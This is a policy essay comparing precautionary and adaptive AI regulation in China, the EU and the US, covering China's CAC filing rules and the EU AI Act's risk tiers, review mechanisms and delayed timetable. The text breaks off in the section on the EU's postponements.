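# Adaptive and precautionary regulation of AI in China, the European Union and the United States

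## The two approaches and how to compare their results

Precautionary and adaptive regulation are two ways for governments to handle a technology whose dangers are not yet well understood. Precautionary regulation restricts a product, or requires proof that it is safe, before anyone has shown that it causes harm. Adaptive regulation is designed to be revised as evidence arrives, through pilots (trials in a few places or at small scale), interim rules or scheduled reviews. Lawmakers developed both approaches for older hazards such as air pollution, food additives and medicines, and now have to decide how much of each to apply to artificial intelligence (AI).

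It is hard to decide when to regulate AI because it spreads fast into places where a mistake can deprive someone of a job or a public benefit. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which compares eight jurisdictions' policies, lists uses such as screening job applicants, supporting medical diagnosis and allocating public resources. It also reports that the price of using a model of a given ability fell more than 280-fold in the two years to late 2024. Newer systems can take several steps and alter an outside system before any person reviews the result. A government may block something useful if it acts early, but the harm may already be widespread if it waits.

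### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. While a technology is young, a government could still control it, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify trying. By the time those effects are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

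This is partly because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains, the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while the harms are usually delayed and spread across everyone. Companies and users therefore acquire a stake in the technology before anyone has a clear case against it. Millions of polluting cars, for example, were on the road before governments began to regulate their emissions.

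Taken literally, the dilemma would make control impossible, but there have been successes over the last few decades. The same article describes three groups of them. In the first, the technology was new but the danger was familiar. A factory process may be novel, for example, but regulators already understand the chemistry of its emissions. The second includes nuclear power and civil aviation, where accidents are rare and hard to predict, but a fairly small number of competent operators run the systems and engineers can build in several layers of safety. The third consists of risks from scientific research itself rather than from technology deployed afterwards. The hard cases are those in which the harm depends on how people respond to an innovation, or in which the technology's capabilities are broad and poorly defined. General-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and go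 into many products, look very much like hard cases. Even in the successful cases, letting controls catch up later works only if the damage in the meantime is reversible.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the dilemma. Genus and Stirling stress his advice to make decisions that people can correct, by keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, and choosing systems that tolerate error. Economists measure part of this idea as the option value of waiting. His advice is close to what regulators now call adaptation. Precaution is a different response to the same dilemma, and its versions differ a great deal.

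### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle goes back to German environmental policy of the 1970s. The standard text for its weak form is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, under which governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty to postpone cost-effective measures. The strong form requires whoever proposes an activity to prove that it is safe. Its best-known text is the Science and Environmental Health Network's 1998 *Wingspread Statement*, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists drew up. The statement also calls for precautionary measures even where cause and effect remain unproven.

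The weak form of the precautionary principle would let a government set limits on a companion chatbot for children while researchers still disagree about whether it is harmful. The strong form would keep the chatbot off the market until its developer had shown that it is harmless.

There are stages in between. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, borrows a ladder from the legal scholar Richard Stewart:

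- Uncertainty does not preclude regulation.
- Regulation includes a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has found harm.
- Developers must use the best available technology unless they can show that the risk is negligible.
- The activity is illegal unless they can show that the risk is negligible.

Sunstein accepts the weak form as a truism worth repeating to people who demand certainty before acting, but he objects to the strong form on logical grounds. Every choice carries some risk, including the choice to do nothing, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids every choice. For instance, a rule that holds back a medicine until its maker proves it safe also withholds it from patients it would have helped. He argues that people find the principle usable only because they look at some of the risks and ignore the rest.

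Defenders reply that this misreads the burden of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* says the principle requires proof only up to some threshold, and calls the demand for absolute certainty a common misconception. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong form because it signals to firms that they must research the risks of what they sell. Sachs's argument seems to me the stronger of the two for AI, because developers know far more about their systems than regulators do. If a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker has a reason not to research its risks.

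In practice, even the EU, which has written precaution into its treaties, uses the strong form sparingly. According to *The precautionary principle*, a summary on the EU's legal portal EUR-Lex, consumers must in most cases demonstrate that a product is dangerous. Medicines, pesticides and food additives are the exceptions. For other products, regulators may shift the burden of proof to producers only case by case.

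An ex ante rule is a duty that a firm must meet before it sells or uses a product. An ex post remedy is a penalty, lawsuit, recall or order that follows harm. Strong precaution always works through ex ante rules, but many ex ante rules are not precautionary. For example, a mandatory brake test before a car goes on sale guards against a danger that is already well understood.

### Adaptation, markets and courts

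Every government eventually changes its rules, often after a disaster, so "adaptive" needs a stricter meaning. The International Risk Governance Council's *A short introduction to 'Planned Adaptive Regulation'* (2015) sets two conditions. Officials must commit at the outset to re-evaluate the policy periodically, and they must set up a way to gather new information for the re-evaluation.

Few programs both gather new evidence and use it to revise their rules. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) examined 32 US initiatives that were supposed to revisit existing rules, most of them in health, safety and the environment. Only five qualified: air-quality standards, aircraft safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. Some of the others changed rules without gathering new evidence, while others gathered evidence without changing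 rules. The highway safety agency, for example, studied the effects of its past rules, but staff knew of no case in which it had used the studies to adjust them. Six initiatives were policy statements that promised a review every two, three or five years, and the paper found no confirmation that any agency had kept the promise. The count is rough because the search was informal and covered only one country, but it is a good reason to distrust a review clause until a review has been carried out.

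Regulators have legitimate reasons to avoid revising rules. A rule that may soon disappear is hard to enforce, and reopening old rules uses up budget that agencies want for new ones. Firms may also prefer a poor but stable rule to a better one that keeps changing. IRGC concedes that periodic review could discourage investment, but argues that the underlying conditions change anyway, and that a scheduled revision is easier to plan for than an abrupt one after a crisis.

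Some governments rely instead on markets and on liability, the legal duty to compensate people one has harmed. The case for markets rests partly on the economists' view that they produce information and put it to use. Hurwitz and Manne (2023) start from this view in *Towards a Theory of Dynamic Regulation* and argue that regulation should also work as a process of discovery, accepting uncertainty that legislators usually ask agencies to remove. Liability applies after harm has occurred, but a firm that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. Neither markets nor liability meets IRGC's conditions, because nobody has committed to a review or to collecting the data. Courts learn about the harms that someone sues over, so they may never hear about harms that are thinly spread or hard to trace.

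### Strict or lax, rigid or revisable

A rule's timing and strictness don't determine how easily it can be changed. US air-quality law, for example, is both strict and revisable. The Clean Air Act takes a precautionary approach by requiring standards with "an adequate margin of safety", but it also requires a scientific review of each standard every five years. McCray and colleagues found that by 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had adjusted its standard for airborne particles three times since 1980. The EPA first measured all suspended particles, then those under 10 micrometers, and then those under 2.5, as studies linked smaller particles to illness. Reviews of the various pollutants tightened some standards and relaxed others.

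European law also combines precaution with adaptation, at least on paper. Under the European Commission guidelines in *Commission adopts Communication on Precautionary Principle* (2000), officials should review precautionary measures periodically and amend them as the science develops. Article 7 of the EU's *General Food Law* allows only provisional measures where the science is uncertain, and requires their review within a reasonable time.

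Regulation can also be lax and rigid. The US Congress can displace state law, a power called pre-emption. If it blocked state rules on some AI product and set no standard of its own, the product would face few restrictions, and the states could not add any when evidence of harm appeared. A government could also be lax and revisable, by letting a product go on sale while collecting data on its performance and keeping the power to recall it. Critics of precaution often object to rigidity, and critics of the market approach often object to slowness, so both complaints may be more about how easily rules can be revised than about how strict they are.

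### Lags and errors

Five measures make it possible to compare results across systems.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | Time from the first documented harm to the first official finding that it exists | A medicine injures patients, but the regulator learns of it only when doctors suspect the drug and report it |
| Response lag | Time from that finding to a binding rule or order in force | After cargo doors on the DC-10 airliner failed in flight, critics charged that the US aviation regulator had resisted the fix that accident investigators recommended |
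| Revision lag | Time from evidence that a rule is wrong or outdated to its change | The EPA fell behind on its five-year reviews, and began several only after lawsuits led to court orders |
| False alarm | A restriction on something that later proves safe | A regulator bans a sweetener over a suspected cancer risk that later studies rule out |
| Missed harm | A harm that the rules allowed and that later proves real | Regulators accepted the link between asbestos and lung disease too late to prevent severe damage |

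The sweetener example is made up. The examples of the three lags draw on McCray and colleagues, and the asbestos example draws on the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Detection lag is measured from a documented harm, so a country with a timid press or few lawsuits can seem to detect harms quickly only because nobody recorded the early cases. A precautionary rule may take effect before any harm occurs. There is then no response lag to measure, and any drawback of the rule appears as a false alarm.

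False alarms are also harder to spot than missed harms. Asbestos left patients and medical records, but a ban on a harmless product leaves little evidence of the mistake, because the people who would have benefited do not know it and the ban prevents the experience that would have shown the product to be safe. A simple count of known mistakes will therefore tend to make strict rules look better than they are.

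With the same evidence, a regulator can miss fewer harmful AI systems only by restricting more harmless ones, and vice versa. Scientists conventionally guard against false positives, which here means finding harm where there is none. Several philosophers of risk argue that regulators should instead guard against false negatives, since wrongly believing a substance safe can be disastrous. Better evidence eases the trade-off, and quick revision makes either mistake shorter and so less damaging. Revision lag therefore matters as much in this comparison as the speed of the first response.

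### Three jurisdictions and four kinds of evidence

China writes narrow rules for one use of AI at a time and requires filing, a procedure by which providers register an algorithm or model with the internet regulator. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts uses into risk tiers, each with its own legal duties, and imposes the heavier duties before sale. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute and relies on existing agencies, courts, state laws and voluntary standards. Journalists often reduce these differences to labels that need testing, as in the Euronews headline *Laws, pledges or an iron grip?* (2026). Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, found neither side categorically more precautionary than the other across a range of older risks, and recent AI regulation doesn't fit simple labels either. The EU, often seen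 as rigid, amended the timetable for several of its high-risk duties in 2026. The US quickly reversed its federal policy in January 2025 by revoking an executive order on AI safety, but this followed a change of president rather than a review of evidence.

Four kinds of evidence can help compare the two approaches. Legal texts show which duties exist and when legislators changed them, but little about enforcement or results. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own scoring of national policies. Formal models show under which assumptions early restriction is better than waiting, but not whether AI meets those assumptions. Large-sample studies of older technologies, such as pesticides and drugs, can estimate how often early rules were mistaken, but their findings may not apply to AI. Timelines of AI harms that all three jurisdictions have faced measure the lags directly,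 but there are only a handful so far. China, the EU and the US also differ in their courts, press and politics, so a shorter lag in one place does not prove that its regulatory approach caused it.

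## China: narrow rules for one use at a time, revised often

China has no general AI law. Since 2022 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has led other ministries in writing a series of binding rules, each covering one kind of service. Zhang (2026), a Chinese legal scholar who supports this method, explains in *Progressive AI regulation* that officials wait until an application causes visible problems, write a rule for it, and build the next rule on that one. On that description, China looks like a clear case of adaptive regulation. The filing procedure fits less well, because a company can't open a chatbot to the Chinese public until the regulator has reviewed it. That requirement comes close to the strong form of precaution.

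### The rules in order

| Rule | Draft | In force | Covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions on algorithmic recommendation | August 2021 | March 2022 | Feeds, rankings, search filters, dispatch systems | File the algorithm; let users turn personalization off; no unfair price differences |
| Provisions on deep synthesis | January 2022 | January 2023 | Software that generates or alters text, voices, images and video | Label synthetic content; verify users' identities; file the algorithm |
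| Interim measures on generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | Chatbots and other generators open to the public | Use lawful training data; keep out banned content; pass a security assessment if the service can sway opinion |
| Measures on labeling AI-made content | September 2024 | September 2025 | AI-made text, sound, images and video | Add a visible label, and a hidden one in the file's metadata |
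| Interim measures on human-like interactive services | December 2025 | July 2026 | AI companions and virtual characters | Disclose that the character is an AI; protect minors |

Recommendation algorithms decide which videos, products or search results a user sees. According to Zhang, the worries that led to the 2022 rule included information bubbles, manipulation of public opinion and unfair competition. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) note in *A Full Survey of China's AI Regulations* that the rule also bars platforms from using a customer's preferences and buying habits to set unreasonable price differences. Platforms must also offer a mode for minors that limits content and screen time.

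China wrote the deep synthesis rule in response to realistic fake images and voices. Most of its duties fall on the company that offers the service, which must also supervise the firms that supply its technology and the people who use it. Generative AI was harder to regulate by use because a chatbot has no single use, so the 2023 measures regulate the public service and leave the development of the underlying model largely alone.

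Labeling was one of several duties in the deep synthesis rule before it got its own rule in 2025. Zhong (2026), in *How Should Legislation Tackle the Problems of AI Governance?*, reports that a university team's sample survey in late 2025 found users had become almost 40% more inclined to question content of unknown origin. The same team helped to trace a cross-border fake-news case in which hidden labels cut the search from the usual 72 hours to 12. This evidence is thin because it consists of a single case and a survey by people involved in the work. Zhong adds that many short videos and livestreams still carry no label.

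The 2026 rule on human-like services addresses emotional dependence on AI companions and limits minors' use. Officials have also added two measures that apply across different uses of AI. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, brought AI into national legislation for the first time, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. In April 2026 ten departments issued trial guidelines that require AI organizations to set up ethics committees. The guidelines also require government-convened experts to review systems that can influence public opinion or affect people's emotions.

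### How the CAC makes a rule

Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe four tiers of Chinese law in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*. From highest to lowest, they are laws from the national legislature, regulations from the State Council (the cabinet), rules from single departments or local governments, and guidance documents. The CAC's AI rules are in the third tier, so they need no vote in the legislature. The CAC publishes a draft, normally takes public comments for about a month, revises the text and issues it jointly with the other ministries involved. Four departments signed the labeling measures and seven signed the generative AI measures.

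This makes the process quick. The five rules took effect four to twelve months after their drafts were published. If a draft counts as the first official finding of a problem, that interval is the response lag.

The rules lose some authority because they are made so quickly. A lawyer Zhong interviewed explains that a court can use the 2023 measures when considering how much care a developer owed, but not as a direct legal basis for finding copyright infringement. Older, more general laws therefore still govern questions about who owns training data or who pays when a model causes damage.

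Two of the five rules have "interim" in their titles. Zhang reads this as a sign of openness to change that leaves room for a fuller law. But the 2023 measures have no expiry date or review schedule, and the CAC was still filing services under them in November 2026. They therefore don't meet IRGC's definition of planned adaptation, and China mostly adapts by adding new rules alongside the old ones.

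### What changed between April and July 2023

The generative AI measures are the best example of a Chinese rule changing under criticism. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the CAC published a draft of the measures on April 11, 2023. The final text, dated July 10, was softer than the draft in at least seven places.

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public | Serving the public only, with an explicit exemption for companies and institutes that develop or use the technology without doing so |
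| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Users' identity | Providers must collect real identities | No such clause |
| Banned output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
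| Security assessment | Every product, before it serves the public | Only services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilization" |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Up to 100,000 yuan, plus suspension or termination | Warning, public criticism, order to correct, then suspension |

Several of the April duties were impossible to meet. Developers could not guarantee that a language model's output was true, and still cannot, so the duties, read literally, would have banned the product. The July text changed these duties to require effort rather than guaranteed results. The change to the scope mattered just as much, because it let laboratories and companies experiment internally without asking permission.

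Some of the softening was smaller than it looks. The deep synthesis rule already required providers to verify users' identities, and it still applied to most chatbots. The ban on content that subverts state power or damages national unity and the duty to uphold "core socialist values" both remained unchanged.

The CAC had issued the draft alone, but the state planning commission and the ministries of science and industry, whose job includes helping the industry grow, also signed the final July text. It added articles encouraging work on chips, algorithms and shared data. The new signatories' involvement probably explains some of the softening, though none of these bodies published its reasoning.

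All this happened before the rule took effect. It shows that the CAC can correct a bad draft in three months, which is fast, but the 2023 text offers no example of the CAC correcting a rule that had performed badly in use.

### Filing and security assessment, step by step

China runs two kinds of filing. Algorithm filing dates from the 2022 rule and works mainly as a register: a provider has ten working days after launch to describe its algorithm and submit a self-assessment. Wang and colleagues count more than 2,579 entries by August 2024. The filing of generative AI services is much more demanding and comes before launch. A provider goes through roughly these steps:

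1. It works out whether the service needs filing. An internal tool doesn't, but almost any chatbot open to the public does. An app that merely calls a model someone else has filed needs only a simpler registration with the local internet office.
2. It tests its own training data and model, or hires another body to do so, and writes a security assessment.
3. It sends the assessment to the provincial internet office with supporting material, such as its list of blocked keywords, its test questions and its user agreement.
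4. The provincial office checks the documents, tries out the model, and passes the case to the CAC in Beijing for a further review.
5. The CAC adds the service to its public list and gives it a number. The provider must then display the model's name and number in the product.

The tests are based on *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. A national standard on the same subject followed in 2025. The 2024 document sorts 31 risks into five groups: content that violates socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct such as stealing trade secrets, violations of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medical advice. A provider must have a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and draw at least 1,000 of them for a test. At least 90% of the answers must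 be acceptable.

A model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The second set includes questions on China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer can't pass the test by blocking every sensitive subject.

The measurements behind these thresholds may be imprecise. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small changes of wording made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20%. With a pass mark of 95%, a swing of that size could change a model's result in either direction. The same weakness affects any system that approves models based on a fixed set of questions.

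The register has grown quickly. At the end of 2025, 748 services had completed filing and local offices had registered another 435 apps or functions, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). In Fudan University's May interview *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), the policy researcher Yao Xu put the number of filed models at nearly 800. By October 31, 2026, there were 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps or functions, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026). So China filed 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025.

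Filing clearly doesn't stop large numbers of companies from launching products. It's much harder to tell how many harmless products it delays or deters, because the CAC publishes the services that pass, but only it has a record of those that fail or are abandoned.

### One law or many small steps

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law for submission to the legislature, but no draft was submitted. Academics wrote their own drafts in the meantime, and Wang and colleagues compare the two best-known ones.

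The *Model Artificial Intelligence Law*, from a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, first appeared in August 2023 and reached version 2.0 in April 2024. It would create a national AI authority and a "negative list" of high-risk activities under strict oversight, while other activities would need only a simple registration. The *Scholarly Draft Proposal* of March 2024 has no such list. It applies its heavier duties to "critical AI", meaning systems that significantly affect infrastructure, individual rights or society, and developers would notify the government instead of seeking approval first. The law would presume developers at fault for harm caused by critical AI unless they proved otherwise, but people harmed by other AI would have to prove fault.

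The academy's draft would apply more controls before launch, while the scholarly draft would rely more on liability afterwards. Both would sort AI by risk, as the EU does.

Yao Xu argues against passing an all-encompassing AI law. He thinks AI changes so fast that a law written in a hurry would soon be out of date, and he sees the EU's trouble applying its own act to high-risk systems as a warning. He prefers "moving fast in small steps", which means adjusting existing rules, and he thinks the filing method itself may need reform. He still thinks China should try the EU's idea of sorting AI by risk.

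Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, favors continuing to regulate sector by sector until lawmakers understand how the technology develops, how industries use it and how well the current rules work. But he also wants filing and security assessment eventually moved to a higher tier of law to give them more authority, according to Legal Daily's *China Proposes Faster Legislation for the Healthy Development of AI* (2026). Zhejiang University's expert draft of October 2026 responds to companies' objections to duplicate compliance work and too many procedures before launch, according to Caixin's *Zhejiang University Draft of an AI Law Released* (2026).

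The case for small steps is strongest where the technology is still changing, as with AI companions. It is weaker on liability, copyright and the powers of regulators, where the CAC's rules rank too low in law to settle much and firms would benefit from stable rules. A short framework law could cover those subjects and leave technical duties to departmental rules. The government seems to be moving roughly in that direction. Caixin's *China to Accelerate Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) reported that in November 2026 an official of the state planning commission promised faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" AI law and on separate legislation for data, computing power and important uses. It also noted that China did not yet have a national AI law.

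### Objections and replies

Critics say that the Chinese system mainly protects the state. Levy and Perl argue that a service's risk class depends chiefly on its power to shape political discourse, and much less on its potential harm to individual rights. The filing trigger supports their argument because it is based on a service's potential to influence public opinion and mobilize the public. The testing requirements also support it. The 2024 document recommends at least 200 blocked keywords for each risk under socialist values, compared with 100 for each kind of discrimination.

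However, that group of risks also includes violence, obscenity and harmful false information, and the duties that apply after launch are broader. The rules on price differences, labeling and AI companions protect consumers in ways that have little to do with politics. So the objection is right about the test before launch but overstated about the rules as a whole. In comparisons between countries, a long list of filed services is therefore evidence that China checks what chatbots say about the state, but only weak evidence that it checks whether they are safe in other respects.

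A second complaint is that the rules are vague. Wang and colleagues quote the legal scholar Angela Zhang's prediction that China's approach "will likely remain broad and vague". Terms such as "social mobilization" could cover almost any popular app. Defenders can point to the technical standards, which turn broad duties into numbers that a firm can test against, and loose wording lets officials apply an old rule to a new product without amending it. But vague terms lose the benefit that Yao Xu claims for regulation, which is that clear boundaries reduce uncertainty and so help innovation.

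Enforcement also depends heavily on campaigns, in which officials pursue one kind of abuse for a few months. In July 2026 the CAC reported that a campaign against misuse of AI had so far led to action against more than 14,000 AI products and the removal of over six million items (Merits & Tree, *Artificial Intelligence Monthly*, 2026). Those products number more than six times the services and apps that had completed filing or registration by October. Many of them had presumably never gone through review, so the check before launch covers only part of the market, and enforcement against the rest depends on when officials decide to look. Campaigns let officials act quickly against a new abuse, but they give companies little idea of what to expect in the months between them.

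The most serious objection for this comparison is that China's detection lag could look shorter than it is. The Communist Party controls the press and the courts, and platforms delete posts on official instruction, so harms that embarrass officials, such as a mistake by a police or welfare algorithm, may never become public.

Two of the cases that Zhong describes fit this worry. During their own inspections, police found a company processing face data without the required privacy assessment, and Shanghai prosecutors discovered a model that would generate images of soldiers smoking and showing tattoos. One strength of this approach is that no victim had to bring either case, but officials chose what to look for. Chinese media do report harms by private firms. In April 2026 they covered a company that had turned a departed employee into a digital worker, which set off a wide public argument.

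Courts may become a better source of information. On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes, discussed in *The Supreme Court Draws Red Lines for AI* (Cheng, 2026). People whose faces appear in sexual deepfakes can ask for an immediate order to stop the abuse. If a company holds the relevant records and refuses without good reason to produce them, the court may accept the other side's account of what they contain. Cheng expects that rule's value to depend on how judges apply it.

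## The European Union: duties set by risk before sale

The EU covers almost every use of AI in one law, the AI Act, whereas China has added a rule for each kind of service. Smuha writes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that most governments' initiatives on AI had been ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, but the EU chose binding rules. The heaviest of these apply before a product goes on sale. As of December 2026, companies don't have to meet most of them because the Act applies only in part. It will take full effect in 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

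### Four tiers

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes four risk tiers.

| Tier | What the law demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Nobody may sell or use the system | Software that reads employees' emotions at work |
| High risk | The maker must meet detailed requirements before sale and monitor the product afterwards | A tool that ranks job applicants |
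| Transparency risk | People must be told that they are dealing with AI | A customer-service chatbot |
| Minimal or no risk | Nothing new | A spam filter |

A system's tier depends mostly on its use. Emotion-reading software is illegal in offices and schools, except for medical and safety uses, but at a border crossing the same software is classed as high-risk rather than banned. General-purpose AI models have separate duties that depend on their capabilities.

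The Act classes AI systems as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI that is a product regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, which has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, border control, and justice and democratic processes.

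Legislators chose the high-risk uses in advance, so a product can be high-risk without having harmed anyone. Its maker has to show that it meets the requirements, which is close to the strong form of precaution. But the makers of most products on the Annex III list assess their own compliance.

### A hiring tool, from design to use

Under the Act, a company that sells software to read CVs and rank applicants is the provider, and an employer that uses the software is the deployer. The Act's third chapter, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, sets out the steps the provider must take.

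The provider must first classify its product. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, but the Act exempts listed systems that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory job, such as converting CVs into a single format. The exemption never covers profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of people's characteristics, so a tool that ranks applicants can't use it. Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a human makes the final choice. A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before sale and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment.

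The provider must also identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against thresholds set beforehand. It must repeat this risk management throughout the product's life. For a hiring tool, the obvious risk is discrimination. If a model learns from a firm's past hires, and the firm rarely hired women with career breaks, the model may rank such women lower. The provider must therefore check that its training data are representative and look for bias in them. It may process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, if no other data would reveal the bias, but it must delete them afterwards.

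The provider also compiles a technical file on how it built, trained and tested the system. The software has to keep automatic logs and let a recruiter understand and override its rankings. The provider gives the employer instructions that include the system's known limits.

The provider then carries out a conformity assessment, which establishes whether a product meets the legal requirements. For most Annex III systems, including hiring tools, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* has the provider check its own quality-management system and technical file, with no outsider involved. If satisfied, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, registers the tool in an EU database and adds the CE marking, which shows that a product complies with EU rules. It may then sell the tool in all 27 member states.

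This is a weaker check than China's review of chatbots before launch, because no European official has to examine a hiring tool until something goes wrong. But the EU's requirements are much broader and relate far more to the people the system judges.

After the sale, the provider must collect data on the tool's performance under a written monitoring plan. It must also report serious incidents, including breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights, normally within 15 days of learning of them. According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale, then has seven days to take appropriate measures and must tell the public bodies that protect those rights.

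That is a short response lag, but it is counted only from when somebody notices the problem. A rejected applicant can't see how the tool ranked everyone else, and the provider may never learn whom the employer hired. The Act requires employers to tell applicants that they are using such a tool, and applicants can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. But detection will still depend heavily on how hard providers look for bias that they would then have to report.

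### What standards and notified bodies do

The Act's requirements are general. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, without giving a number or a test. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the detail. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the Commission's request, and the Commission publishes a reference to each one in the EU's Official Journal. A product built to the standard is then presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't must show compliance another way, and the authorities may not accept its case.

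This gives the writers of the standards a great deal of influence. The University of Turku reports criticism that the process is opaque and that well-resourced technology companies could capture it. If the standards are late or unsuitable, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" instead.

Notified bodies are independent organisations that national authorities approve to assess products. Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones, such as remote face recognition, can currently need assessment by a notified body. A biometrics provider that has applied harmonised standards in full may assess its own system, but otherwise it must use a notified body. Makers of some Annex I products face a similar choice. Late standards therefore create more work for notified bodies. A country can't approve any notified bodies under the Act until it has set up the authority that approves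 them.

### The parts meant to let the Act adapt

The Act contains at least five ways to adjust without starting again.

| Mechanism | How it works | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power to amend Annex III | The Commission adds, changes or removes high-risk uses, unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months | None; the first review proposed no change |
| Scheduled reviews | The Commission reassesses the high-risk list and the bans every year, with wider reviews later | One yearly report, in May 2026 |
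| Guidelines | The Commission explains how it reads the law | Final on the bans and on transparency; draft on high-risk classification |
| Codes of practice | Companies and other participants draft voluntary rules that firms can use to show compliance | One for general-purpose models, published in July 2025 |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Firms test products under a regulator's supervision | Deadline for every country to have one moved to August 2027 |

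The Commission can add a use to Annex III only if it belongs to one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk at least as great as the uses already listed. Adding an area or a ban requires new legislation. The Commission could therefore quickly add a new kind of credit scoring, but it has more trouble with AI companions and self-help chatbots, which mostly fit none of the listed uses.

The guidelines have tended to arrive late. The Commission had to explain the high-risk classification by February 2, 2026, but released only a draft, in May (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The target for the final version is the end of 2026 (EU AI Regulation Decoded, 2026, *Draft high-risk guidelines*). The Commission published the transparency guidelines on July 20, 2026 (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia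 para los proveedores*), 13 days before the duties began. Guidelines are also easier to change than a law because they have less force. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) acknowledge that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The reviews come closest to planned adaptation, because the law itself sets their schedule. The European Commission's *Article 112* provides for yearly reports on the bans and the high-risk uses. The Commission must review the eight high-risk areas by August 2028, the whole Act by August 2029, and enforcement by August 2031.

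The first yearly report, for 2025, came out on May 20, 2026. It covers 3,791 incidents that an OECD database collected, mostly from news coverage, between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. About 10% involved products such as medical devices and self-driving cars, and around 30% deserved a closer look. That last group included several uses already on the high-risk list, such as an algorithm that flagged people on housing benefit for fraud and led to unnecessary investigations.

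The European Commission consulted the public and received 547 responses. About a fifth of respondents wanted changes to the high-risk list. The report counted everyone who skipped the question as content with the list, which probably overstates how satisfied people were.

The Commission did not change the list. It promised to monitor several uses that people had proposed, including tenant screening, car insurance, debt collection and AI companions, saying there was too little practical experience to justify doing more. The national governments it consulted mostly agreed.

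That was reasonable in May 2026, but the reasoning is circular. The Commission wants evidence from enforcement before it changes the list, but enforcement of the high-risk rules hasn't begun. The EU has since postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, among others, so for now providers have no high-risk incidents to report. The Commission also expects evidence from the sandboxes, but they now have an extra year to open. The yearly reviews will continue, but those before 2028 will have to rely mainly on press reports and consultations.

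The report did identify one gap, AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, had written a ban into their drafts two months earlier, so the review confirmed a change that was already under way. The AI Act is still much closer to IRGC's planned adaptation than any of China's rules are, but so far the EU has been better at holding reviews than at gathering new evidence for them.

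### Why the timetable slipped

The Act takes effect in stages, starting with the bans in February 2025. Rules on national authorities, notified bodies and general-purpose models followed on August 2, 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Act*. Annex III duties were due in August 2026, and duties for AI in regulated products in August 2027.

This order made sense only if the supporting institutions were ready well before the duties applied, and they weren't. In the recitals (the explanatory preamble) of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators blame the late preparation of standards and the late creation of authorities and assessment arrangements in the member states, but they don't explain either delay.

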